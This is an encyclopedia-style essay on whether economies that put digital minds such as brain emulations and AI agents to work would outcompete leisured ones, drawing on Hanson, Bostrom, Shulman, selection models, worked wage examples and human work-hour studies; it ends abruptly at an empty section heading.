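# Whether economies that use digital minds productively outcompete those that do not

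## What the question asks

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It might be an emulation, a software model of a particular human brain detailed enough to behave as that person would, or an AI system with a mind of its own. There has been a small literature since the 1990s on what would happen if such minds became cheap and numerous, and part of it concerns competition. A society could put its digital minds to work, or it could let them rest, play and live for their own sake. Hardware that runs a mind at leisure could instead run one at work. If two societies choose differently, the one that puts its minds to work might outgrow the other, replace it, or force it to change.

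### Digital minds

*Digital People FAQ* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes digital people as having moral value and human rights, as other people do, and as dealing with their surroundings with at least the skill and ingenuity of people today. "Digital person" is therefore a narrower term than "digital mind", since a mind on a computer might lack the interests and moral standing of a person. Karnofsky adds in a note that the two properties could be found entirely separately, in a world with highly capable AI systems that lack consciousness and conscious beings that have few skills. This possibility matters for competition because, if the workers are not persons, a society can keep all its persons at leisure and still have a full workforce, giving up only the hardware that the leisure uses.

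Consciousness makes little difference to output. Karnofsky thinks digital copies of people would be just as productive if they felt nothing. So one can ask which economies would win the competition without first settling which digital minds are conscious, although what the losing economies stand to lose depends a great deal on which ones are.

Unlike human workers, digital minds can be copied for the price of the hardware. A human worker needs nine months of pregnancy and years of upbringing and schooling, whereas a copy of a trained engineer starts out trained. Robin Hanson observed in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that a population of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build the machines to run them, if someone would pay the factories. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that someone would have a reason to pay as long as a new machine's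 output covered the cost of making it. A productive society could therefore turn its earnings directly into more workers, and a small difference in how two societies use digital minds could compound.

Owners of digital minds can also pay for more hardware to run them faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains, given enough hardware. They cite Hanson's estimate that doubling the speed would at first take nearly twice the hardware. Running a mind more slowly saves money. In Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), temporary copies finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, which they live very slowly and cheaply.

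Finally, an operator can pause a digital mind by saving its state and stopping the computation. The saved mind takes up storage but no processing power, and when it resumes it has no experience of the gap. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest keeping saved copies of early AI systems so that they can receive benefits later, once safety concerns have eased. A paused mind might never be restarted, but that risk may be much smaller than the risk that a human who puts off leisure for fifty years will die before enjoying it.

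### Productive and idle use

Two societies could own identical hardware, each with enough to run one million digital minds at human speed. The first runs a million engineers, who design chips, power stations and software, sell what they make, and spend part of the proceeds on more hardware. The second runs a million people who play music, tend virtual gardens and argue about philosophy with their friends. If these people were copies of the engineers, the two societies would have the same hardware and talent, and would differ only in what their minds do.

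The first society puts its minds to productive use: they do work whose output someone can sell, invest or use for defence. The second puts them to idle use, which covers rest, play, retirement and private enjoyment, with no output that others can use. Whether an activity is productive or idle is separate from how much it is worth. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) lists activities that arguably give human life much of its meaning, among them humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, sport and scientific discovery. Most of these are idle in this sense, though scientific discovery is productive whenever other people can use the discovery. Some minds also enjoy their work, so pleasure does not make an activity idle. In Karnofsky's scenario, some digital people design virtual environments and sell access to others who visit them for fun; the designers' time is productive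 and the visitors' time is idle. A break that a worker needs in order to work well afterwards is harder to classify. How much rest adds enough output to make up for the time it takes is an empirical matter.

Most real societies would mix the two uses. The idle share, written *u*, is the fraction of an economy's productive hardware given to idle use. It is zero in the society of engineers, one in the society of leisure, and 0.2 in a society that gives a fifth of its machines over to leisure. Because minds can run at different speeds, *u* can differ enormously from the idle share of the population. As an invented example, suppose a society able to run a million minds at human speed sets aside a tenth of its hardware for retirees who run at one thousandth of that speed. If the hardware a mind needs falls in proportion to its speed, and storage needs none, that tenth supports 100 million retirees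 alongside 900,000 workers. There are more than a hundred retirees for each worker, yet *u* is only 0.1. Each retiree, however, experiences less than nine hours in a calendar year.

### Displacement, dilution and forced conversion

One society can outcompete another in several senses, and much of the disagreement over the question comes from confusing them. Bostrom compares what he calls eudaemonic agents, which keep up the activities people value for their own sake, with agents that devote everything to multiplying. In one outcome, displacement, the multipliers gradually obtain the eudaemonic agents' resources, and the eudaemonic agents die out. In the other, dilution, the eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up a steadily smaller share of the population and control a steadily smaller share of the world's wealth.

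An economy can be diluted and still grow very rich. If two economies start at equal size and one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent (again, illustrative figures), then after a century the slower one is seven times its original size, but its share of the combined total has fallen from a half to about 27 per cent. After five centuries it has grown some 20,000-fold and its share is below 1 per cent.

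Hanson and Bostrom disagree about whether anyone should mind this outcome. Hanson tells readers who would not want to copy themselves that their descendants can expect to form a "rich but marginalized lineage". He finds this tolerable because people who own a broad spread of assets could stop working and still get richer. Bostrom considers the same outcome a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents lose nothing they now own, because the multipliers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes. He compares the outcome with what these people might have had, whereas Hanson compares it with their own past. Bostrom also doubts that a dwindling minority could protect its property forever. If he is right, dilution would eventually lead to displacement, but a difference in growth rates would not be enough to cause that second step without something else, such as theft,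 conquest or hostile legislation.

The remaining possibility is forced conversion, in which a society survives by giving up its preferred arrangement. Bostrom expects that powers which favour eudaemonic activities over economic output would have to drop those policies or become marginal or extinct. A government that foresees defeat may cut back on leisure before any rival has overtaken it. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how forced conversion might happen between states. If some nations restrict the most productive kinds of emulation and one does not, and if economies can double within weeks, the unrestricted nation could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. The others might abandon their rules to prevent that.

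Guive Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that when farming spread, foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Those who took up farming left descendants, so counting survivors would not have shown that their way of life had disappeared. Similarly, in a world with digital minds, a leisured society may last a thousand years but lose its leisure in the process.

### Lineages, firms and states

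The competitors could be of very different kinds. The smallest is a lineage, which is all the copies descended from one original mind. A lineage that lives on wages has to rent its hardware, and Shulman argues that in a fully competitive market, wages would fall until they only just covered the rent. A lineage that was even modestly more productive could then outbid another for the hardware they both need, and lineages living on wages could not afford leisure. A lineage that owns capital is much safer, because it can pay the rent from its returns.

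A firm need not provide any leisure, since it can hire minds for their working hours and leave them to pay for their own rest. A firm that runs idle minds on its own machines has higher costs than its rivals and may fail. If it does, digital employees who live on its servers might lose their home as well as their job. This is one reason why the regulators in Karnofsky's scenario require every new digital person to start with a prepaid, long-term hosting contract.

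Unlike lineages and firms, states can tax work, subsidise leisure, limit copying and defend territory, so an idle lineage could live securely inside a state that chose to protect it. But the state itself has rivals. Hanson argued in 1994 that a ban on emulations in one country would merely delay their arrival unless there were a world government or strong agreements between governments. Bostrom argues more generally that a local power that controls selection within its borders still faces it in competition with other powers. He therefore thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control selection permanently. But Assadi suggests that local authorities could ignore competitive pressure and do as they liked if defence became much easier than attack.

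A result about one kind of competitor therefore does not carry over to the others. Idle lineages might vanish from a state that flourishes. A state that shelters them might be secure or might fall behind its neighbours, depending on conditions unrelated to the lineages.

### How the question developed

In 1994 Hanson supposed that emulation would arrive before human-level AI, and argued that cheap copying would make Darwinian selection a strong force on values again. Successful lineages, he thought, would give up "frills" that did not add enough to long-term productivity to justify keeping them. In 2004 Bostrom described where this might end, in a world of all work and no fun, and asked what could prevent it. Shulman added in 2010 that groups of copies whose members accept deletion for the good of the group would have a large economic advantage, and extended the argument to rivalry between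 nations. In 2021 Karnofsky brought the growth side of the question to a wider readership with *The Duplicator*. He argued that copying people would restore an old feedback loop, in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas. In his account, the loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Assadi described a more general possibility, an "evolutionary future" in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, counts leisure among the goods that intense competition might erode, but distinguishes the labour that competes from the values that direct it. Later that year Beren Millidge questioned the premise in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, pointing out that plankton have competed fiercely for a very long time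 and still include a great variety of species, with no single winner.

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do a great deal of paid work, especially in programming. It is unsettled whether any of them is a person. Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2023 that it was "not obvious" whether present or near-term AI systems were conscious to some degree, and philosophers disagree about whether moral standing requires consciousness. Emulated people remain hypothetical. Existing economies therefore have plenty of digital labour, but no population of digital minds that everyone would agree has moral standing.

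### What could count as evidence

Nobody can observe a society of digital minds, so the evidence is indirect and mostly theoretical. Arguments from selection can show which way competition pushes once minds differ, pass on their traits and compete for the same hardware, but not how fast it pushes or whether laws and defences would hold it back. Analysis of institutions addresses whether such protections could last, but it can establish only that they would be stable under stated conditions, not that anyone will build them. Growth models quantify what an economy loses through leisure. Given an idle share and a rule for how output becomes new hardware, they can be used to work out whether the leisured economy ends up smaller by a fixed proportion or falls further behind every year, and the answer can depend on that rule. The theory of trade and saving covers what a smaller or slower economy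 can still buy, learn from others and keep.

The available observations come from humans and present-day AI. Experiments on work breaks measure how much rest raises human output. Their results should apply reasonably well to emulations, which would start out with human fatigue and boredom, but much less well to AI systems that do not tire. More productive societies have encountered less productive ones throughout history, but those societies also differed in weapons, diseases and population, and none could copy its workers. Economic statistics, compared with simulations of AI labour, can show how quickly digital work is currently adding to growth. They contain almost no information about how much leisure would reduce output, because the AI systems behind the figures are used for work.

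## Selection among copies inside one economy

Natural selection requires individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that affect how many offspring each individual leaves. Digital minds could meet all these conditions inside a single economy, without war or rivalry between states. Some minds would work longer hours for less money than others. A copy would share the attitudes of the mind it came from. If every mind has to pay for its own hardware, minds that earn more can afford more copies.

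### From willing copies to low wages

People already differ in how willing they would be to copy themselves. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would become emulations if they could, make many copies of themselves, and happily give up leisure to make more. Even if most people refused, a few volunteers could make enough copies to become the majority.

Inheritance would be much stronger among copies than in human families, because a workaholic's copy starts with the same habits and memories, while a workaholic's children may take life easy. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors. Reproductive success need not rise over the generations in this model, because a successful system may design worse ones. Average success does climb to the highest level within reach if that level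 is finite and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which is equally successful and only reproduces itself exactly. An emulation that keeps a backup and copies from it nearly meets the second condition, but an AI system that redesigns every successor might not. The selection argument is therefore stronger for copied people than for self-modifying AI.

Hanson worked through the link between earnings and copying in 1994, using an imaginary contract lawyer who has become an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any wealth it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above her minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and still be glad to exist. She therefore keeps agreeing to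 copies until wages fall to her minimum. The competent lawyer with the lowest minimum keeps agreeing after the others have stopped, so wages in contract law end up near that minimum and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that lawyer.

Hanson describes two limits at which wages could stop falling. Wages reach the limit of values when almost no capable emulation thinks another copy worth making at the going wage. They reach the limit of subsistence when living any more cheaply would reduce a mind's output so much that it could not afford even the cheaper life. He expects wages to fall past the first limit, because copying at low wages selects for willingness to accept them. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable borrowers with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay.

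In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates the wages of emulations, which he calls "ems". Once about 1,000 people have been scanned and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. In an Econlib post about the book, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes a passage that gives two assumptions behind the fall in wages: enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. In a 1998 mailing-list post, Hanson argued that the size and speed of the machines would affect how many emulations there were at first, but not the prediction of subsistence wages.

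Poverty in this world would not involve hunger or squalor. Ems spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings and need not feel pain or exhaustion. But they have little leisure, and Hanson suggests that they might work 12 hours of each subjective day (a day as the em experiences it). Copies called "spurs" do most of the work. They start at the beginning of a working day and retire or end by its close, often after a task lasting about an hour. Ems that live longer become inflexible after a few subjective centuries and can no longer compete with younger ones. They can then retire at a very slow speed, which costs little. Hanson compares these retirees to ghosts. An upheaval in the faster society around them could end their lives after they have experienced little of their retirement.

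### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that enough hardware to run one mind at human speed rents for $1 an hour, and that factories will supply as much hardware as anyone wants at that price. Two minds produce the same amount per hour of work. One works 24 hours a day. The other works 16 hours and spends 8 at leisure, but still pays rent for all 24. The second mind's hardware therefore costs $24 a day, so it breaks even at an hourly wage of $24/16, or $1.50.

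At a wage of $2, both minds make money. The full-time worker clears $24 a day and the rester $8, so the full-time worker can pay for copies three times as fast. As the copies look for jobs, the wage falls. At $1.50, the rester breaks even, while the full-time worker still clears $12 a day. It can keep copying itself profitably until the wage falls to $1.00. At that wage, the rester earns $16 a day and owes $24, a loss of 33 cents for every hour it runs. The full-time worker clears nothing, and the benefit of its long hours goes to the people who buy its work.

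This assumes that rest does not improve work. If rest made the mind that rests 50 per cent more productive per working hour, the two minds would break even at the same price for their output.

The rester could try to save money by pausing or slowing down during its time off. The table compares the options at a wage of $1.00, assuming that the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed and that storage is free.

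| Use of a 24-hour day | Hardware cost | Earnings | Balance | Leisure experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works 24 hours | $24.00 | $24.00 | $0 | None |
| Works 16, rests 8 at full speed | $24.00 | $16.00 | −$8.00 | 8 hours |
| Works 16, pauses for 8 | $16.00 | $16.00 | $0 | None |
| Works 16, rests 8 at a thousandth of full speed | $16.01 | $16.00 | −$0.01 | 29 seconds |

Pausing or slowing down eliminates a mind's deficit only by cutting its leisure. An hour of experience costs $1 at any speed, and a slow mind spreads its hours over more calendar time. But a paused mind with $8 saved can wait until hardware costs 50 cents an hour, then enjoy 16 hours of leisure instead of 8.

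Savings make a bigger difference. The rester's shortfall of $8 a day comes to $2,920 a year, which a 5 per cent return on $58,400 would cover. A mind that never works needs $8,760 a year, or capital of $175,200. If it runs at a thousandth of human speed, it needs capital of about $175. A worker paid exactly $1.00 an hour can save nothing, but one working full time at $1.01 could save $87.60 a year and, after two years, retire permanently at that slower speed.

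How close wages come to the cost of hardware therefore matters a great deal. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2016), reviewing *The Age of Em*, asked whether Hanson meant wages 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent, and thought he was hinting at 50. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says that wages would "barely cover the cost for an em to exist". In the example, a wage 50 per cent above the hardware cost allows exactly 8 hours of leisure a day. A 12-hour working day requires a wage of twice the hardware cost, which is well within Hanson's factor of four. So ems living at subsistence by Hanson's standard could still have half of each day off work. Whether they could keep that time off depends on whether some other kind of worker could do without it.

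### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom describes a world of all work and no fun as one of two possible end points, without claiming that either will happen. Its workers are still conscious, but those who do nothing except intense, repetitive work leave the most copies. Play and friendship no longer help anyone multiply, even if they helped our ancestors do so.

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", competition acts on parts of minds. Researchers learn to isolate mental abilities as modules and connect modules from different emulations. An emulation first buys arithmetic from a specialist supplier, then language, and finally decisions about its own life. Emulations that keep these abilities are less efficient than those that buy them, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables. The resulting society might be very wealthy and technically advanced, yet contain nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom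 allows that abilities might work best in roughly human-sized bundles if each module has to fit the others closely, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive by being useful as a signal. A peacock's tail shows that its owner can bear the burden, and parties, jokes and poetry may likewise advertise qualities that are hard to observe directly. But many such displays serve to attract mates, which emulations don't need because they reproduce by copying. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly may also provide the same information using far fewer resources. Even if burdensome displays survived, they could be worthless in themselves, as when rival chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed property to compete for prestige.

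In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan thought Hanson had not followed his own argument far enough. He asked why employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people would not choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson does expect workaholics, but he also expects ems to be married, religious and extraverted more often than people are today, because he thinks such people are more productive. On that view, some items on Bostrom's list would survive because they help people work. Hanson's 1994 argument about "frills" already allowed for this, since he counted "leisure" among the investments that could earn a lineage a return. Leisure would survive up to the point where another hour of it earned the lineage less than an hour of work would.

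### Groups that accept deletion

Shulman describes how emulations could work without time off. Human output varies enormously with tiredness, distraction and boredom, but an emulation could save its state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, its operator would start a copy from that moment, delete it once the task was finished, and run another fresh copy on the same hardware. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Longer jobs would need new saved states along the way, taken after the copy had learned what the job required. Most minds would object to being deleted so often, but Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that would accept it for the sake of shared aims.

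Suppose this method doubles the output from each hour of hardware (another invented figure). A superorganism can then sell an ordinary hour's work for 50 cents. Even the mind in the earlier example that works all 24 hours would be 50 cents short for every hour it runs. Selection would then favour minds that were willing to stop existing as well as to give up leisure.

Shulman thinks the gains from improving workers could be even larger, because they would accumulate. A superorganism could teach thousands of its copies by different methods, keep the best performers, delete the others, and start the next round from the best. Because its members share stable aims, it could also limit its own numbers and keep the profit from a better training method without patents. An ordinary lineage that discovered such a method would copy itself freely until wages fell and most of the profit was gone. The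 superorganism could spend its profit on more experiments or anything else its members valued, in principle even leisure, at least until a rival superorganism spent the same money on growth.

Enough people might already have the attitudes needed for this to begin. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Accepting deletion while a sibling copy lives on is a further step that the survey did not cover. People who reject that view of survival might still accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers sometimes accept death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own descendants would want them to care about one another, and could train them to do so.

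Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that some coordination would be worthwhile but doubts that it requires shared values, which he thinks would be expensive to maintain. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that learning back into one mind. A lineage that keeps returning to a single saved version would lose much of what its copies learned. Its best all-round worker might also be worse at each job than a specialist. Making minds more loyal could make them less mentally agile. Property, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits that Shulman attributes to shared values. An em could agree before it was copied that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Hanson thinks some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully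 is likely, but much less than a superorganism would need.

Hanson's own scenario relies heavily on short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. He estimates the saving from spurs at a factor of two or three, which is about what one would expect if an ordinary em must pay to run all day but works only half of it. The two authors disagree about how much loyalty and common purpose such copies need and how large groups of them would become. Both expect selection to favour copies that work without taking time off.

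Ems could still rest under this kind of selection. Suppose that one em rests for 16 hours and then makes 1,000 copies, each of which works for 8 hours and ends. The copies use 8,000 hours of hardware and the original's rest uses 16, so the rest adds only 0.2% to the hardware cost of each hour worked. Every worker remembers having just had a long break. Selection would hardly reduce this kind of rest, because its cost is spread over so many workers. The disadvantage, which Hanson mentions, is that whatever the copies learn on the job is lost when they end.

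### What could slow selection down

A lineage could stop copying itself before its wage fell to the cost of hardware. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies might centralise their decisions about copying to control prices and recover the cost of training. In the worked example, a lineage that stopped at a wage of $1.50 would keep 50 cents per hour. But the plan fails if another lineage can do the same job for $1.49, so it would work best for skills that rivals found hard to match. Governments could limit copying instead. Hanson accepts in *The Age of Em* that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but he thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

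Income from property offers better protection. Hanson expects selection to favour lineages that accumulate wealth rather than those that make the most copies. In his account, emulations that copied themselves wildly would be numerous for a while and then lose out in both wealth and population. Someone who limits copying, he writes in *Racing Toward the Spike*, "might turn an initial nest egg into fabulous wealth". The idle mind in the example, with $175,200 in the bank, does not care whether the wage is $1.50 or $1.00. But if it spends its whole return every year while thriftier lineages reinvest theirs, its share of total wealth still shrinks.

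The owners would also have to keep wanting leisure. Minds change as they grow, learn and acquire new abilities, and some that began by valuing leisure might come to value only expansion. Unless at least as many changed in the other direction, the leisured population would slowly lose members, even if its property was completely secure. These changes are a greater danger than random mutation if, as Bostrom thinks, error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly reliable.

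Selection also takes time. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study AI lineages that can spend resources on helping humans instead of reproducing. Leisure can also divert resources from reproduction, so the arithmetic is similar. If a behaviour reduces reproduction by 5 per cent in each generation and brings no reward, the ratio of lineages that practise it to their rivals falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 generations (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). If leisure reduced reproduction by a third, the ratio would fall below 2 per cent of its starting value in ten generations.

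A type that starts out rare takes much longer to win. Lo and Zhao prove that the average time for a favoured type to catch up with another is at least log(1/*z*)/*g*, where *z* is its starting number as a fraction of the other's and *g* is its advantage in growth per generation. If there is one full-time worker for every million resters, and resters produce 5 per cent fewer copies each generation, the workers need an average of at least about 270 generations to catch up. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, the typical time for a population to come close to its long-run mix ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations. A generation here is a round of replication, so 270 generations would take about nine months with daily copying and 270 years with yearly copying.

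Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two by the calendar. But his typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so it would experience that period as 1,000 years or more, with time for many rounds of copying. If lenders deliberately choose hard workers, a rare hardworking type would also not need hundreds of generations to become common. AI systems might change faster still. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that developers can retrain agents or rewrite their software almost at will, and agents can pass on huge amounts of information quickly, so their adaptation does not face the limits that slow biological evolution.

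A behaviour that slows reproduction can also persist if somebody rewards it. In Lo and Zhao's model, failures occasionally wipe out many members of a lineage together, and humans can choose to restore those that have been helpful. Helpfulness then survives even though it slows reproduction in normal times. A leisured lineage would need similar support, perhaps from people willing to pay for its recovery because they wanted such minds to exist.

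### Selection among present AI agents

Researchers have begun to run selection experiments with real language models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded version of a profitable survivor's. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan around the market.

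One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer and did not charge them for reasoning. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. The other market charged one unit for each token (a small piece of text) and did not penalise mistakes. Average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens per problem, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The prompts that survived in this second market told agents to answer silently and show no steps. In control runs where the experimenters removed agents at random, neither accuracy nor token use changed significantly.

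Tokens are the nearest thing these agents have to running time. Within 25 rounds, the second market eliminated much of the running time that buyers did not pay for, even though agents were using it for useful reasoning. Unpaid leisure would presumably survive no better. When the experiment ended, the average agent was still spending 160 units for every 100 it earned, so selection had not yet brought the population to break-even. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from one original agent, much as Hanson expects a few lineages to dominate each trade. The market that rewarded accuracy kept more variety, with an average of five of the original 20 lineages surviving.

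Other experiments bear on individual steps of the argument. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), 100 small models competed for a fixed amount of computing power and succeeded by leaving exact copies of themselves. The proportion of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations, which suggests that faithful copying can evolve when it is rewarded. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), simple programs had to earn energy to compute and reproduce. They developed strategies that did not destroy their neighbours, so having to earn energy does not always favour destructive programs. But these programs still had to earn their energy, so the result gives no reason to expect idle ones to survive.

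*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, a project outside the laboratory in which an AI agent may produce two offspring once the market value of its cryptocurrency token reaches a threshold, then set at 500,000. This ties reproduction to money, as Hanson's argument requires, but the money comes from enthusiastic investors rather than wages.

People still decide which AI systems run and which ones developers copy. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who is less worried than they are about AI evolution, makes the same distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and compares breeder scenarios to domestication. A breeder could keep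 minds that rest, just as people keep pets that do no work. But a breeder who sells digital labour in a competitive market has a reason to select against rest, because customers who compare prices will favour the supplier whose minds spend the least paid-for time on anything but work.

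## Whether rest and play raise output

The wage example assumed that rest does not improve a mind's work, but people work better after some rest. How strongly selection would disfavor leisure therefore depends on the size of the benefit, and on whether a digital mind could get the same benefit with fewer resources.

### Long weeks in munitions factories

Some of the best evidence on long hours comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. The government had suspended its limits on working time, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed records that investigators collected for a government committee, mostly in 1916. The records cover about 210 men, women and youths in four groups, whose average week varied between 24 and 72.5 hours. The factories paid most of their workers by the piece, so they counted output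 carefully.

Below 49 hours a week, output was proportional to hours. Above 49, each extra hour added less than the one before, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour week. For the same weekly hours, working on Sundays instead of taking them off cut output by about 10 per cent. Pencavel estimates that 48 hours spread over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours spread over seven.

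These hours varied with the army's demands, holidays, illness and shortages of material, rather than being assigned at random. The figures left out people whom long hours had made too ill to work, so the true effect of fatigue may have been larger. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, argues that a long week also harms work the following week, because it leaves too little time to recover.

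Suppose an emulation tired exactly as these workers did and had to run around the clock. It would produce the most by working about 63 of the week's 168 hours. Eight hours of sleep a night would take up 56 of the other 105, leaving seven free hours a day. Working during those hours would reduce its output, so competition would not favor it. However, an emulation has no commute or housework and might recover faster than a munitions worker did. If leisure took its work below 49 hours a week, output would fall in proportion to the hours cut, so a mind that went from 48 hours to 24 would produce half as much.

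### Breaks, sleep and shorter weeks

Short breaks during the day have much smaller effects. In *Frequent short rest breaks from computer work*, Henning, Jacques and colleagues (1997) prompted computer operators to take three 30-second breaks and one three-minute break every hour, on top of their usual ones. Operators took about half of these extra breaks. The study covered 73 operators at one site and 19 at another. It did not use random assignment, and its productivity figures came from company records. At the larger site, neither output nor well-being improved. At the smaller one, productivity rose and operators' eyes, legs and feet were more comfortable, but only when the breaks included stretching.

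Wendsche, Lohmann-Haislah and Wegge (2016), in *The impact of supplementary short rest breaks on task performance*, pooled results from 705 people. Extra breaks took up 9.3 per cent of working time on average, yet the amount of work people did rose by 0.12 standard deviations and its quality by 0.23. These gains are small, but they more than made up for the lost working time, so an owner who cared only about output would still allow the breaks.

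Lost sleep does more harm. In a laboratory experiment on 48 healthy adults, researchers allowed some participants eight hours in bed each night for two weeks and others six or four. Another group went three nights without sleep. The six-hour and four-hour groups did worse on mental tests day by day, until they performed as poorly as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep, but they were largely unaware of the decline. The experiment measured alertness and thinking rather than output at work, but few jobs can be done well without them.

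Trials of the four-day week have mostly measured well-being. The largest lasted six months and covered 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better health. The researchers did not analyse the companies' output. More than 90 per cent of the companies kept the shorter week, so it presumably did not do them serious harm. But they had volunteered for the trial, and had spent about eight weeks beforehand cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time. Some of the benefit may have come from that reorganisation, which does not require a shorter week.

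South Cambridgeshire District Council, in England, tracked its services when it moved to a four-day week in 2023. According to the University of Salford's *Reports showcase four-day week performance* (2025), 21 of the 24 services that researchers monitored improved or held steady over 27 months. Staff had to do all their previous work in about 80 per cent of the hours. But the shorter week also helped the council recruit and keep staff. Job applications more than doubled, and the number of people leaving fell by over 40 per cent, so permanent employees replaced agency workers. An employer of digital minds would not gain from better recruitment and retention, because it can fill a vacancy by making a copy.

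France's move from a 39-hour to a 35-hour week is better evidence of the effect on a whole economy's firms. Salvador (2026), in *France's shorter working week raised productivity without adding jobs at firms*, reports estimates by Pauline Carry and four other economists. Firms' total hours fell by 6 per cent and their value added (the value of what they produced, less what they bought in) by 1 per cent. Output per hour therefore rose by about 5 per cent, but the productivity gain was only 2 per cent after the economists allowed for changes in the workforce's skills. That gain made up for some of the output lost to shorter hours, but far from all of it.

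People can also rest less than their official hours imply. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) describes a company that dropped its compulsory four-day week. Some employees had burned out by working longer days from Monday to Thursday, and some were secretly working on Fridays.

### Copying a rested mind

Shulman's method of saving a mind at its best and running a fresh copy for each short task would make most of this rest unnecessary. The saved mind has already slept, had its day off and recovered from the week before, so every copy starts rested and finishes before it tires. Pencavel also examined hourly output among women cutting shell forgings on shifts of ten and a half working hours. When he fitted curves that could rise before they fell, output peaked between about four and a half and six hours into the shift. An operator might therefore let a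 mind work for about half a shift before saving it.

If hardware costs $1 an hour, an emulation that works 63 hours a week but pays for all 168 has to charge $2.67 for each hour it works. Short-lived copies that share one period of rest could charge little more than $1. This agrees with Hanson's estimate that such copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though he did not derive it from factory records.

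The size of the gain in hourly output is less clear. Shulman expects the gap between a person's best and average performance to be very large, and cites Henning and colleagues among his evidence. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the extra breaks made no difference at the larger site. The sleep experiment is better evidence, but most employees are not as tired as people who have slept four hours a night for two weeks. Much of the advantage would come from not paying for time off, rather than from working faster.

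Jobs that require a lot of preparation would still need some rest. An emulation that has spent six hours reading the papers in a lawsuit is tired, and a copy made at that moment would inherit the fatigue along with the knowledge. Its operator could let it sleep for eight hours before saving it for copying. If 100 copies each worked on the case for an hour, sleep would take up 8 of the 114 hours of running time, or 7 per cent. If only one copy were needed, sleep would take up 8 of 15 hours, or 53 per cent. (The figures are invented.) Rest would therefore persist longest in work where each task requires its own preparation and few copies can share it.

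Shulman's operator can take new snapshots as a mind learns over months or years, but the mind has to keep running to learn, and it accumulates fatigue along with knowledge. Sleep also seems to help people retain what they learned during the day, so a faithful emulation might need sleep to learn, even if it felt alert. Nobody knows whether software changes could remove that need without damaging the mind, though an AI system with a different design might not need sleep at all.

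### Play and new ideas

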